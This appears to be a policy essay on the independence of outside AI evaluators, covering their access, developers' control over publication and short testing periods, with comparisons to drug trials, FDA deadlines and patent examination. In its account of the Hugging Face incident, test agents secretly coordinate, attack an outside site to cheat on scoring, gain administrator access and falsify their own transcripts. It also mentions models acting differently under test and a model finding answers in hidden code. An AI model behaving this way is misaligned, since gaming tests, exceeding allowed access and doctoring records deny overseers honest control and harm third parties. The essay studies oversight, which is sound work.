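| AL1 | Query it, read its reasoning, test earlier checkpoints and a version without refusals, switch filters off | Topics in the training data, tools, the design of safeguards, assertions about internal tests | Does it have obvious dangerous abilities or weaknesses? |
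| AL2 | Also train it on the evaluator's data, change how it selects words, see how likely it was to choose others | Also detailed test methods and deployment settings | How capable is it after serious elicitation, and do its safeguards resist targeted attacks? |
| AL3 | Also inspect and alter its internal calculations | Also full test reports and transcripts, and the make-up of the training data | Is it hiding an ability, and do the developer's reported results hold up? |

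AL1 and AL2 allow at least 20 business days, and AL3 allows more.

The extra access in AL2 can reveal rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who asks 300 times has about a 3% chance of seeing it, but one who can read the probabilities the model assigns to each word can calculate how likely that answer is. Further training can bring out an ability that the model does not normally show. White-box access may help with models that behave differently when they recognise a test, which Apollo Research lists among the limits of testing only a finished model.

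Most of the evidence for white-box methods comes from models whose weights are public. According to Charnock and colleagues, no outside evaluator had tried these methods on a closed model as of January 2026. They thought developers could already provide AL2 access. METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol did not include earlier checkpoints, so it did not meet even AL1.

A higher level does not by itself solve the problem of selected records. At AL1, an evaluator learns about the developer's internal tests from the developer's assertions. For example, OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own results, which METR could not check. Even at AL3, the evaluator would need some way to confirm that the "full" transcripts were all the transcripts that existed.

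The levels also cover only tests of dangerous capabilities and leave out staff interviews and records of how a developer uses AI internally. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) fills much of this gap. It proposes that evaluators have the same access to infrastructure, staff and documents as employees who do similar work, and that the developer would have to give a specific reason for refusing any request. It cites a pilot in March 2026 in which one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

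Two reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report show how much access can vary even with the same developer and evaluator. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. For *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026), Anthropic also shared extensive other data. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The reviews covered different risks, so comparing them cannot show how much the extra data affected the conclusions.

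However, METR (2026) wrote in a June progress report that, in an earlier project, broader analysis and deeper access had let it state a limit on the risk without the caveats its previous projects had needed.

### FrontierMath and a test the developer owned

A commissioner can also hold the test itself, as OpenAI did with the 300 FrontierMath problems it had commissioned from Epoch AI. A developer with the answers could train a model on them, deliberately or by accident, and no one could tell from the score. OpenAI promised verbally not to train on the problems, but Epoch could not check whether it kept that promise.

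Epoch said in January 2025 that its contract had prevented it from disclosing OpenAI's role sooner. It also withheld the solutions to about 50 problems from OpenAI, which would still see the questions. If a model did much better on the other 250 problems than on these, that would suggest it had been trained on their solutions.

This check is reasonable but not very sensitive. If a model solves about a quarter of the problems, chance alone could easily produce a 10-percentage-point gap between the two groups. By the usual statistical standard, the gap would have to be about 13 points to count as evidence of a leak.

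In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its model o3 had scored over 25%. When Epoch tested the version released in April 2025, it scored about 10%. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power or a different selection of problems, and the released model was not the one OpenAI had originally tested. The difference was therefore not evidence of cheating, but it showed how little outsiders could learn from the first score.

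### The investigation of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability in which each agent was supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages on an improvised message board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. They seem to have been looking for information about how the test was scored, so that they could cheat. (A later section considers why assessments before release can miss such a hazard.)

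OpenAI let two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigate on its premises. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes their access in unusual detail. They agreed with OpenAI on seven questions about what the agents did, why, and whether they concealed it. The agreement excluded how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were adequate. According to The Decoder, METR had earlier acknowledged that an investigation covering root causes could take weeks or months.

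The visit was planned to last two days and began on the evening of 29 July. A timeline published by Redwood Research shows that the investigators started with about 80 transcripts, chosen by OpenAI, and about 150,000 entries from the message board. They asked for more and received about 200 further transcripts. They received the full set of 1.2 million entries late on the last day. In their first draft they wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions, partly because they did not know how OpenAI had put the data together.

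On 3 August the evaluators proposed a wider set of data that would let them check whether they had seen all the relevant activity. They were willing to proceed without it if the report described the gap. OpenAI chose to proceed without it, saying the full data would take much longer to assemble. It did invite the evaluators back for 5 and 6 August.

During that second visit, they used the message board to check whether the transcripts were complete. They picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They found transcripts for only three of the 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and concluded that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI had selected the transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face, but this search had missed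 most of the activity.

OpenAI then collected about 1,200 transcripts with a simpler and broader search, and the investigators returned on 15 and 16 August. This time they found the author of 99 of 100 sampled messages. They estimated that they now had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board, with much of the rest lost when transcripts broke off or the agents' computing environments reset.

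On the third visit, the evaluators also learned that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, so that the record showed a different command from the one that had run. They found this in about 7% of the transcripts, always on a small scale as far as they could tell. They found no sign that agents had erased earlier entries, but could not rule it out. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the message board's contents, agents had also gained administrator access to a system that hosted it. An evaluator in this position has to consider whether the software under investigation altered the records, as well as whether the client did.

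The investigators could not run the unnamed research model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators also could not retrieve data from OpenAI's infrastructure themselves, but they could request it, and OpenAI met several of these requests. They spoke in some depth to nine OpenAI researchers.

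Most transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators gave much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free credit from OpenAI. About 5% of the agents in the incident had also run on Sol. The analysis agents produced over a thousand pages and made errors that went unnoticed for some time. The investigators noticed no deliberate deception by these agents but were not confident they would have detected it. Mother Jones fairly called the result "not exactly a complete study", though the investigators had disclosed these limits and could not have covered so much material without AI.

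OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning in the public report, compared with more than 100 in the private one, and removed details of how the main model was trained and used. Wijk and colleagues stated that, apart from the redactions noted in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

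METR said in a footnote that it depends on good working relationships with developers and did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. It wrote that these considerations "impacted judgment calls we made" while drafting, editing and redacting, but that it stood by its substantive conclusions. METR took no payment for the work, so the pressure came from the need for future access. Readers can take this influence into account, but they cannot tell which sentences it affected.

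OpenAI deserves some credit for confirming an embarrassing gap in its data and filling most of it. But if OpenAI had ended the work after the two planned days, the investigators would not have known how much was missing, and readers would have had a much less complete account of the incident.

### Why developers limit access and which controls might help

Developers have good reasons for some limits on access. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without its safeguards. Even grey-box access can help a skilled user work out details of a model's design, and white-box access increases the risk. Attackers also target evaluators' own computers. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole a key to its accounts for public models in March, and that in May they probed its systems but failed to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents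 as near misses.

Trade secrets cause more disagreement. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes information such as computing and training details as commercially sensitive, and adds that some safety information could help people misuse models. Reuters reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI feared that embedded evaluators could take secrets to rivals. But evaluators may need the same information to judge a model's risk. For example, how a developer trained a model is a valuable secret that is also likely to explain the model's bad behaviour.

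User privacy is also a concern, because records of real use can contain medical details or a customer's business plans. It was probably a smaller obstacle in the Hugging Face investigation, where most of the material came from agents running a test.

Keeping the model on the developer's own servers removes much of the risk of stolen weights. Evaluators can work on the premises or through an interface that lets them run experiments without copying the model. In January, Charnock and colleagues also suggested temporary accounts, logs of what evaluators open, and secure reading rooms. Secure enclaves, which let outsiders run calculations on data they cannot see, might eventually allow deeper access, but they are still cumbersome. A developer can protect personal data by removing names or by letting evaluators run approved searches without taking copies. However, systems that protect records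 can also make them too slow to read, as happened with Study 329.

Some controls would weaken the evaluation. Reuters reported discussions about having company staff observe embedded evaluators as they work, and about barring those evaluators from working at another developer at the same time. Employees may speak less freely in front of an observer. The bar would address the risk of leaks, but in such a small field it would also make evaluators more dependent on each developer. Cooling-off periods, which Charnock and colleagues mention in their September paper, would also restrict evaluators' later work, so the length of these periods matters.

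Under another common rule, "least privilege", evaluators get only the information they need for their task. This is good security practice, but a developer that decides what evaluators need also controls what they can discover. Evaluators could instead pick their own samples from the full records on the developer's premises, with limits on what they take away. The Hugging Face investigators did something similar with an OpenAI researcher. Together they examined about 18.8 million files and directories outside the set OpenAI had given the investigators, and confirmed that these did not look like messages between agents.

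Developers can evidently give evaluators fairly deep access when they choose to. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that in October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and internal tools, with access meant to be broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, the researchers' open letter of September 2026, asks evaluators to disclose the nature of their access. For METR, that could include saying whether it had found records that Anthropic's risk staff could open but it could not.

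## Who controls what is published

An evaluator can have full access, find a serious fault and still be unable to publish it. How much readers learn depends on what the contract lets the commissioner do to the report. Suppose a draft contains the sentence "The safeguards blocked 60 of 100 attacks, which is inadequate for a model this capable." The table shows how five common powers, from weakest to strongest, could affect that sentence.

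| Power | What the commissioner can do | What a reader can still learn |
|---|---|---|
| Comment on a draft | Argue that "inadequate" is too harsh and leave the decision to the evaluator | Everything the evaluator still wants to say |
| Correct facts | Have the figure changed if the records show 63 blocked attacks | The evaluator's judgement and the corrected figure |
| Remove confidential material | Strike out the figures | That the evaluator thought the safeguards inadequate, but not why |
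| Approve the text | Withhold approval until "inadequate" becomes "open to improvement" | Only what both parties accept |
| Forbid publication | Stop the whole report | Nothing, perhaps not even that an evaluation took place |

The wording of a contract can give the commissioner more power than the name of a right suggests. A right to correct facts can extend to the evaluator's judgements if the commissioner decides what counts as a fact. A right to remove confidential material comes close to a veto if the contract treats nearly everything the evaluator learns as confidential. A right to approve the text lets the commissioner block publication, unless the contract sets a date after which the evaluator can publish anyway.

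A redacted report looks complete if the evaluator may not say that something was removed. Lucas Sato of METR listed what METR had cut from its 2025 report on GPT-5: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report. He said that none of this affected METR's conclusions. Readers had to take his word for that, but they knew roughly what was missing.

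When a commissioner forbids publication, readers can infer much from the silence only if they know about the evaluation. In a hypothetical example, 20 of 100 products have a serious fault. Evaluators examine 50 products at random and find that 10 are faulty, and the commissioners suppress those 10 reports and publish the other 40. A reader who knows which products were examined can tell that the 10 with missing reports are faulty. Other readers see 60 products without a report, of which 20 are faulty, so a missing report raises the chance of a fault only from 20% to 33%.

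A commissioner can also influence a report without using any of these powers. Evaluators know that the commissioner will read their draft and later decide whether to invite them back, so they may choose a mild phrase such as "open to improvement" from the start. The commissioner then has nothing to remove, and the evaluator can truthfully state that nobody asked for a change. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of the commissioner's influence. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR made the same point about its own judgement calls in the Hugging Face report.

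### Publication clauses in drug trials

Oostrom's study of psychiatric drugs traced most of the sponsorship effect to selective publication. Trial contracts help explain how sponsors can select what is published. *Constraints on Publication Rights in Industry-Initiated Clinical Trials* (Gøtzsche and colleagues, 2006) examined the protocols of 44 published trials that ethics committees in Copenhagen and Frederiksberg had approved in 1994 and 1995. Forty of the protocols (91%) described publication constraints. In half of the 44, the sponsor owned the data, had to approve the manuscript, or both. None of the published articles mentioned these constraints.

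In 16 of the trials the sponsor could also see results as they accumulated, and in another 16 it could stop the trial at any time for any reason. A sponsor with both powers could end a trial that was going badly, leaving no finished result to suppress.

In *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights*, Kasenda and colleagues (2016) examined 647 protocols for trials with industry involvement that six ethics committees approved between 2000 and 2003. Of these, 456 mentioned a publication agreement, and 393 of those (86%) gave the company a right to review or disapprove manuscripts. Only 39 set no constraints. The 86% includes protocols that only let the company read and comment as well as protocols that let it refuse consent.

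Kasenda and colleagues had access to the agreements for 268 published trials, and 197 of the articles (74%) did not report them. In another comparison, 25 articles implied that the authors had been free to publish, but the protocols for 18 of them contained restrictions. Some authors may not have known what the protocol said, or may have thought a right of review was too minor to mention.

Neither study shows how often sponsors used these rights, but the maker of Synthroid, a widely used thyroid drug, did use them. In the late 1980s, the company paid for a study by Betty Dong of the University of California, San Francisco, that compared Synthroid with three competing products. Dong found all four equivalent. Her contract barred her from publishing without the company's written consent. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* accepted her article, but she withdrew it in January 1995,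 shortly before publication, under threat of legal action. The company said the study was flawed. The article appeared in April 1997, after the *Wall Street Journal* reported the dispute and the FDA put pressure on the company.

Universities can refuse to let a sponsor control what they publish. Mello, Clarridge and Studdert surveyed administrators at 107 American medical schools for *Academic Medical Centers' Standards for Clinical-Trial Agreements with Industry* (2005). About 85% said their offices would not approve a contract that let the sponsor revise manuscripts or decide whether to publish. The administrators were describing their own standards, so the contracts they signed may have been weaker. Medical schools can turn down a sponsor because they have many other possible ones, but an AI evaluator that wants to test an unreleased model can get access only from the company that built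 it.

### What evaluators report about pressure

Contracts show what a commissioner may do, but much of the pressure on evaluators arises in conversation. *You Want Me to Do What?* (Morris and Clark, 2013) surveyed 940 members of the American Evaluation Association, which mostly represents evaluators of social, educational and health programmes. Forty-two per cent said that someone had pressed them to misrepresent findings at least once. The pressure came most often from the commissioner, who typically wanted the programme to look better than the evidence justified.

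The question covered whole careers, so the 42% is not the share of evaluations affected. Evaluators who had experienced pressure may also have been more likely to respond. Respondents decided for themselves what counted as misrepresentation, and a commissioner who objects to a sentence is sometimes right. On the other hand, the survey could not count evaluators who had softened a report without noticing any pressure.

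Pleger and colleagues (2017) compared surveys of evaluators in the United States, Britain, Germany and Switzerland. They found that pressure on evaluators was common in all four and took broadly similar forms, so it does not seem to come from one country's contracts or professional culture.

*Evaluation under Contract* (2014), by the LSE GV314 Group at the London School of Economics, surveyed about 200 academics who had done research for the UK government. Many reported that officials had tried to influence their work, including by asking for changes to drafts. But the academics often resisted, and the group did not find that the government simply got the results it wanted.

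Those academics usually had a university salary and other research to return to, so losing a government contract would seldom have ended their careers. The survey therefore suggests that evaluators can withstand considerable pressure over a draft if their careers don't depend on the commissioner, but it offers less reassurance about evaluators whose careers do.

### The negotiations of October 2026

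In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence". Reuters reported on 13 October that, as of 5 October, both companies were still privately seeking strict editorial control over embedded evaluators' publications, according to two people familiar with the talks. By 8 October, one person said, the talks between Anthropic and some evaluators appeared to have moved on.

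The sources were anonymous, and Anthropic disputed part of the account. It said that seeking significant control did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria and conclusions and decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports, and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

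In its reply, OpenAI describes a weaker power over publication than the one in the contract excerpts it published in November 2025. Those excerpts, from agreements on pre-deployment assessments, require assessors to submit any publication to OpenAI "for review and approval in writing". OpenAI said then that it reviewed publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It may have changed its policy since, or may use different terms for embedded work.

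Reuters also saw a contract of a type that AI developers already use with evaluators. It can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Technology companies routinely ask suppliers for this restriction, and its effect depends on what the contract counts as confidential. In OpenAI's excerpts, confidential information includes the outputs of any model that the public cannot use on the proposed publication date, and any work the evaluator has produced with that model.

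Under that definition, many findings about a model stop being confidential when it is released. But if OpenAI shelves a model because an assessor found something alarming, the assessor's results remain confidential. (Under another excerpt, confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets.) A model can endanger the public even if the public cannot use it. Most of the agents involved in the attack on Hugging Face, for example, ran on an unreleased research model.

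On 15 October, Anthropic announced three tiers of access with different publication rights, as described in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*:

- In the first tier, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- In the second, they receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact material, but the evaluators can challenge the redactions in public.
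- The third adds employee-like access and has similar publication rights. METR is in this tier.

Anthropic said it could not veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices, and that any redactions it required would be narrowly defined. METR may publicly question a redaction as long as it does not reveal the withheld information. These terms are much better for readers than those both companies had reportedly wanted ten days earlier.

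SecureBio is in the first tier. It published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report. A company can reasonably be more careful early in a partnership. But Reuters also reported that Anthropic would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review. SecureBio therefore has to write its review knowing that Anthropic will then decide whether to move it to a higher tier.

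### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published an evaluation that is the most revealing test so far of a right to redact. METR assessed how much Anthropic's use of AI was speeding up the company's own research, which matters because faster progress leaves less time to find and fix dangerous behaviour. METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews. METR saw data on training, computing power and the scores of unreleased models.

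METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's team disagreed about parts of this assessment.

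The main published evidence is an index of benchmark scores, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores for Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast from October 2025 onward as they had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR's two explanations for the lower figure were that earlier scores may have understated Anthropic's abilities, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

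METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that the latest internal model made them around 12 times as productive, but METR considered this very weak evidence because speeding up one person's work does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR saw no obstacle likely to stop further progress within 12 months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion because its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the work.

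Readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind these conclusions. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the agreement let Anthropic redact any non-public information, but it also let METR disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether its findings depended significantly on them. METR used that right at the top of the report and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

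Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of the company's safety work, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, ETV Bharat reported. But he said that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He thought Anthropic had made the right call, though it was still weighing the costs and benefits.

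Preventing harm is a better reason to withhold evidence than avoiding embarrassment, and it may well apply to some of the evidence. But a method for training models faster is both a hazard and a valuable trade secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether safety or commercial interest decided a particular redaction. Anthropic could have removed the same passages for purely commercial reasons and given the same explanation.

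The redactions also matter more here than they would in a simpler evaluation. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. If the evidence had pointed clearly one way, a competent evaluator's summary might have been enough. When experts who have seen all the evidence disagree, readers would benefit from weighing it themselves. METR said that the public had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

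Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, had described this problem six weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She argued that the study of how humans might lose control of AI was still too young for evaluators simply to verify companies' claims. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, so readers who are given a conclusion without its evidence have to trust a judgement made without an agreed standard.

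Most of METR's work has not been heavily redacted. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that, except where noted, none of the companies had redacted anything important to its conclusions. When METR (2025) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage by its models, it could read what Anthropic had removed from the public version, and found the redactions justified on balance. This arrangement lets an outsider vouch for the redactions, although readers still cannot see what was removed. The redaction in November was heavier, probably because the work concerned what speeds up AI research, and evidence about that is unusually useful to competitors.

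Even with most of the evidence removed, the public learned things that Anthropic had not told it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public risk report in August described the speed-up from AI as substantial but still less than twofold. The private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. The public sentence was arguably accurate, but "roughly two" would have given readers a better idea of what the company believed. Only someone who had read both versions could have pointed this out.

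Anthropic let METR publish the conclusion even though its tone was unwelcome. In September, Amodei had called on the industry to slow down, and his company now had to respond to headlines saying it was speeding up. METR also criticised the company's risk report. An evaluator without real independence would probably not have published either finding.

But the report also contained some good news for Anthropic. The company was planning to sell shares to the public later that month, and investors may like to hear that its models are improving twice as fast. McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. A finding that hurt the company's sales or share price, with no good news to offset it, would have been a harder test of the agreement.

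### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees willing to talk to them, and a contract with the evaluator does not protect those employees. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

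Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR. It gave no details of what he had said or when, and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents were thinking.

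Balesni said that OpenAI had told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denied. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the researchers said in their open letter that he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Wang wrote that remaining staff would conclude that they could lose their jobs for working closely with outside groups.

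OpenAI replied on 9 October in a statement quoted by Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It said a thorough investigation had found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter", and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. It said it had never dismissed anyone for raising such concerns, and that many of its researchers already worked productively with outside safety organisations. It gave no further details because it generally keeps employment matters private.

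Outsiders cannot tell from this who is right. The researchers have an interest in their version, and OpenAI has published no evidence for its own. A company must be able to dismiss someone who leaks secrets, and a disclosure can be improper even when an evaluator is involved. But even if the dismissals were justified, OpenAI's silence about what the three did wrong will probably lead employees to avoid some conversations with METR that would have been allowed, because they do not know which one was improper. The Hugging Face investigators would probably have learned less if the researchers they interviewed had been that cautious.

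Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. So far it has not. On 22 October METR published an account of a three-week attack on OpenAI's internal monitoring by one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, who found new vulnerabilities. In November METR was among the four assessors that signed agreements. But the attack took place before the dismissals, and neither the account nor the agreement shows whether OpenAI's staff now speak to evaluators as freely as Korbak did.

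## Short evaluation periods

An evaluator that has good access and controls what it publishes can still run out of time. If a developer has already chosen a release date, it has to fit outside testing into the days left before then. If that time is cut, the evaluator will usually keep its standard tests, which run automatically and produce the numbers readers expect.

Open-ended search is the easiest work to drop, because nobody knows what it would have found and the report looks complete without it. Repeat runs are also tempting to cut. A model that succeeds at a dangerous task in 30% of attempts will fail a single attempt 70% of the time but fail five in a row only 17% of the time.

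Odd results take an unpredictable amount of time to follow up, so an evaluator with two days left may note a strange transcript and move on. It may also skip checking its own tools. If missing software makes a task impossible, the model's failure looks the same as a harmless model's. In their January paper on access, Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack the time to design new tests, adapt old ones or re-run tests that failed.

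A small cut to an evaluation period can greatly reduce the time left for testing, because some work takes the same time however long the evaluation lasts. SecureBio had four days with OpenAI's model Astra instead of five. If setup and report writing took two days, that cut would have reduced testing from three days to two. A larger team can make up for some lost days, but evaluators often need the result of one test before they can choose the next.

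### Why short tests tend to reassure

When a model fails a dangerous task, the evaluator knows only that it failed with those prompts, tools and attempts. A genuine success shows that the model can do the task, so the best result so far is a lower bound on its ability. More elicitation can raise that bound but cannot lower it.

Suppose a model has a dangerous ability that ordinary prompts do not bring out, and each day of elicitation has an independent 10% chance of revealing it. The chance of finding it is

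1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34% after four days

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88% after 20 days

Evaluators try their most promising methods first, so the fourth week probably adds less than the first. But an evaluator that stops early still reports less ability than it would have found later.

Short tests can also exaggerate danger. GPT-5.6 Sol found the expected answer to one of METR's tasks in hidden source code, and an evaluator without time to read the transcripts might have counted that as a success. Charnock and colleagues expect longer evaluations to reduce both false alarms and missed dangers, though a developer is more likely to dispute the false alarms.

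### Drugs approved just before a deadline

In 1992 Congress let the FDA collect fees from drug companies. In return, the agency agreed to review 90% of new drug applications within set deadlines, which were six months for priority drugs and 12 months, later cut to 10, for most others.

In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared drugs that the FDA had approved shortly before these deadlines with drugs it had approved at other times. They reported that 14% of the drugs approved near a deadline later had a severe safety problem, compared with 3% of the others. A severe problem meant withdrawal from the market or a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label. After the FDA pointed out mistakes in the data, Carpenter published corrected figures of 15% of 88 drugs and 5% of 226, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA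 Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, checked whether the deadlines had changed when the FDA approved drugs. A priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, after the deadline, the approval rate had fallen to about a twelfth of its peak. Before 1992, approvals had not bunched in the sixth month. For standard drugs, the peak in approvals moved from month 12 to month 10 when the deadline was shortened from 12 months to 10.

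Carpenter and colleagues then followed 337 drugs after approval, adjusting for the disease treated, the drug's novelty and the company's experience. Compared with other drugs, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a new black-box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. The second figure is probably imprecise because withdrawals are rare. They suspected that the rush mainly harmed the last stage of review, when the FDA settles a drug's warnings and risk-management plan. If so, more time might often have led to a better label rather than a rejection.

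They also explained why an agency might accept this trade. A missed deadline is visible at once and could have cost the FDA part of its funding, while the harm from a poor decision appears slowly and is hard to measure. An AI evaluator is in a similar position, because a shallow report is harder for most people to notice than a late one.

The FDA disputed the findings from the start. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reported that the agency could not reproduce the 2008 numbers, and that a senior official said it approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. In Carpenter's corrected data only 88 of 314 drugs fell into that group, so the two sides evidently counted differently. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, later re-ran the 2012 analysis with what they considered clean data and additional explanatory factors. The link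 they found was "neither robust nor statistically significant". Nardinelli was an FDA economist defending his own agency, but Carpenter had already had to correct his data once.

Difficult drugs may take longer to review and also turn out to be more dangerous, which could explain the pattern without any effect of haste. This explanation is incomplete, since the comparison group included drugs approved after the deadline, which had presumably been difficult too. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, examined approvals around dates that have less to do with the drug. Across the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, 18.64% of approvals came in December, more than twice the share expected if approvals were spread evenly across the year. Approvals also rose at the end of each month and before national holidays. Cohen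 and colleagues found that drugs approved in these rushes were associated with more hospitalisations, life-threatening incidents and deaths, especially the drugs that regulators had hurried most. The study was not an experiment, and regulators could have chosen which drugs to finish before a holiday, but its results make difficulty alone a less convincing explanation.

The FDA is like a commissioned evaluator in that company fees paid for about half of its spending on new drug reviews in 2008. But Congress set the deadlines, and the FDA had months for each review and could refuse approval. An outside AI evaluator given a week usually cannot stop a release.

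### Patent examiners with less time

The strongest evidence that lack of time itself changes decisions comes from the US Patent Office. Examiners spend an average of 19 hours on each application, spread over several years. The law presumes that an application deserves a patent, so an examiner who cannot state a reason to refuse must grant the patent. Examiners get less time per application with each rise in pay grade. In artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, the time allotted falls from 45.1 hours at a junior grade to 23.4 at a senior one.

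Frakes and Wasserman (2014) used data on 1.4 million patent applications to follow the same examiners through promotions that reduced their time per application. With less time, examiners searched less for earlier inventions. Halving the time raised the share of applications granted by 9 to 19 percentage points, after allowing for years of experience. The extra patents seemed to be of lower quality, because owners renewed them less often and other patents cited them less.

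Examiners also refused fewer applications for obviousness. To show that an invention is obvious, an examiner usually has to find several earlier documents and explain why a skilled person would have combined them. So the examiners cut back on the slowest kind of search. A hurried AI evaluator might similarly drop its open-ended work and keep its standard tests.

Comparing examiners with their own earlier records rules out the possibility that lenient examiners are more likely to be promoted. Supervisors also assign applications more or less at random within a technical group, so promoted examiners should not receive easier cases. The most senior promotions reduce supervision as well as time, and the reduced supervision could explain some of the increase in approvals, but the lower promotions cut time without changing supervision. The same researchers later checked the results against legal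 challenges and the decisions of foreign patent offices. According to Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, the extra patents did seem to involve more mistakes, while applicants refused by hurried examiners were no more likely to appeal. Lack of time therefore seems to have caused wrongful approvals more than wrongful refusals.

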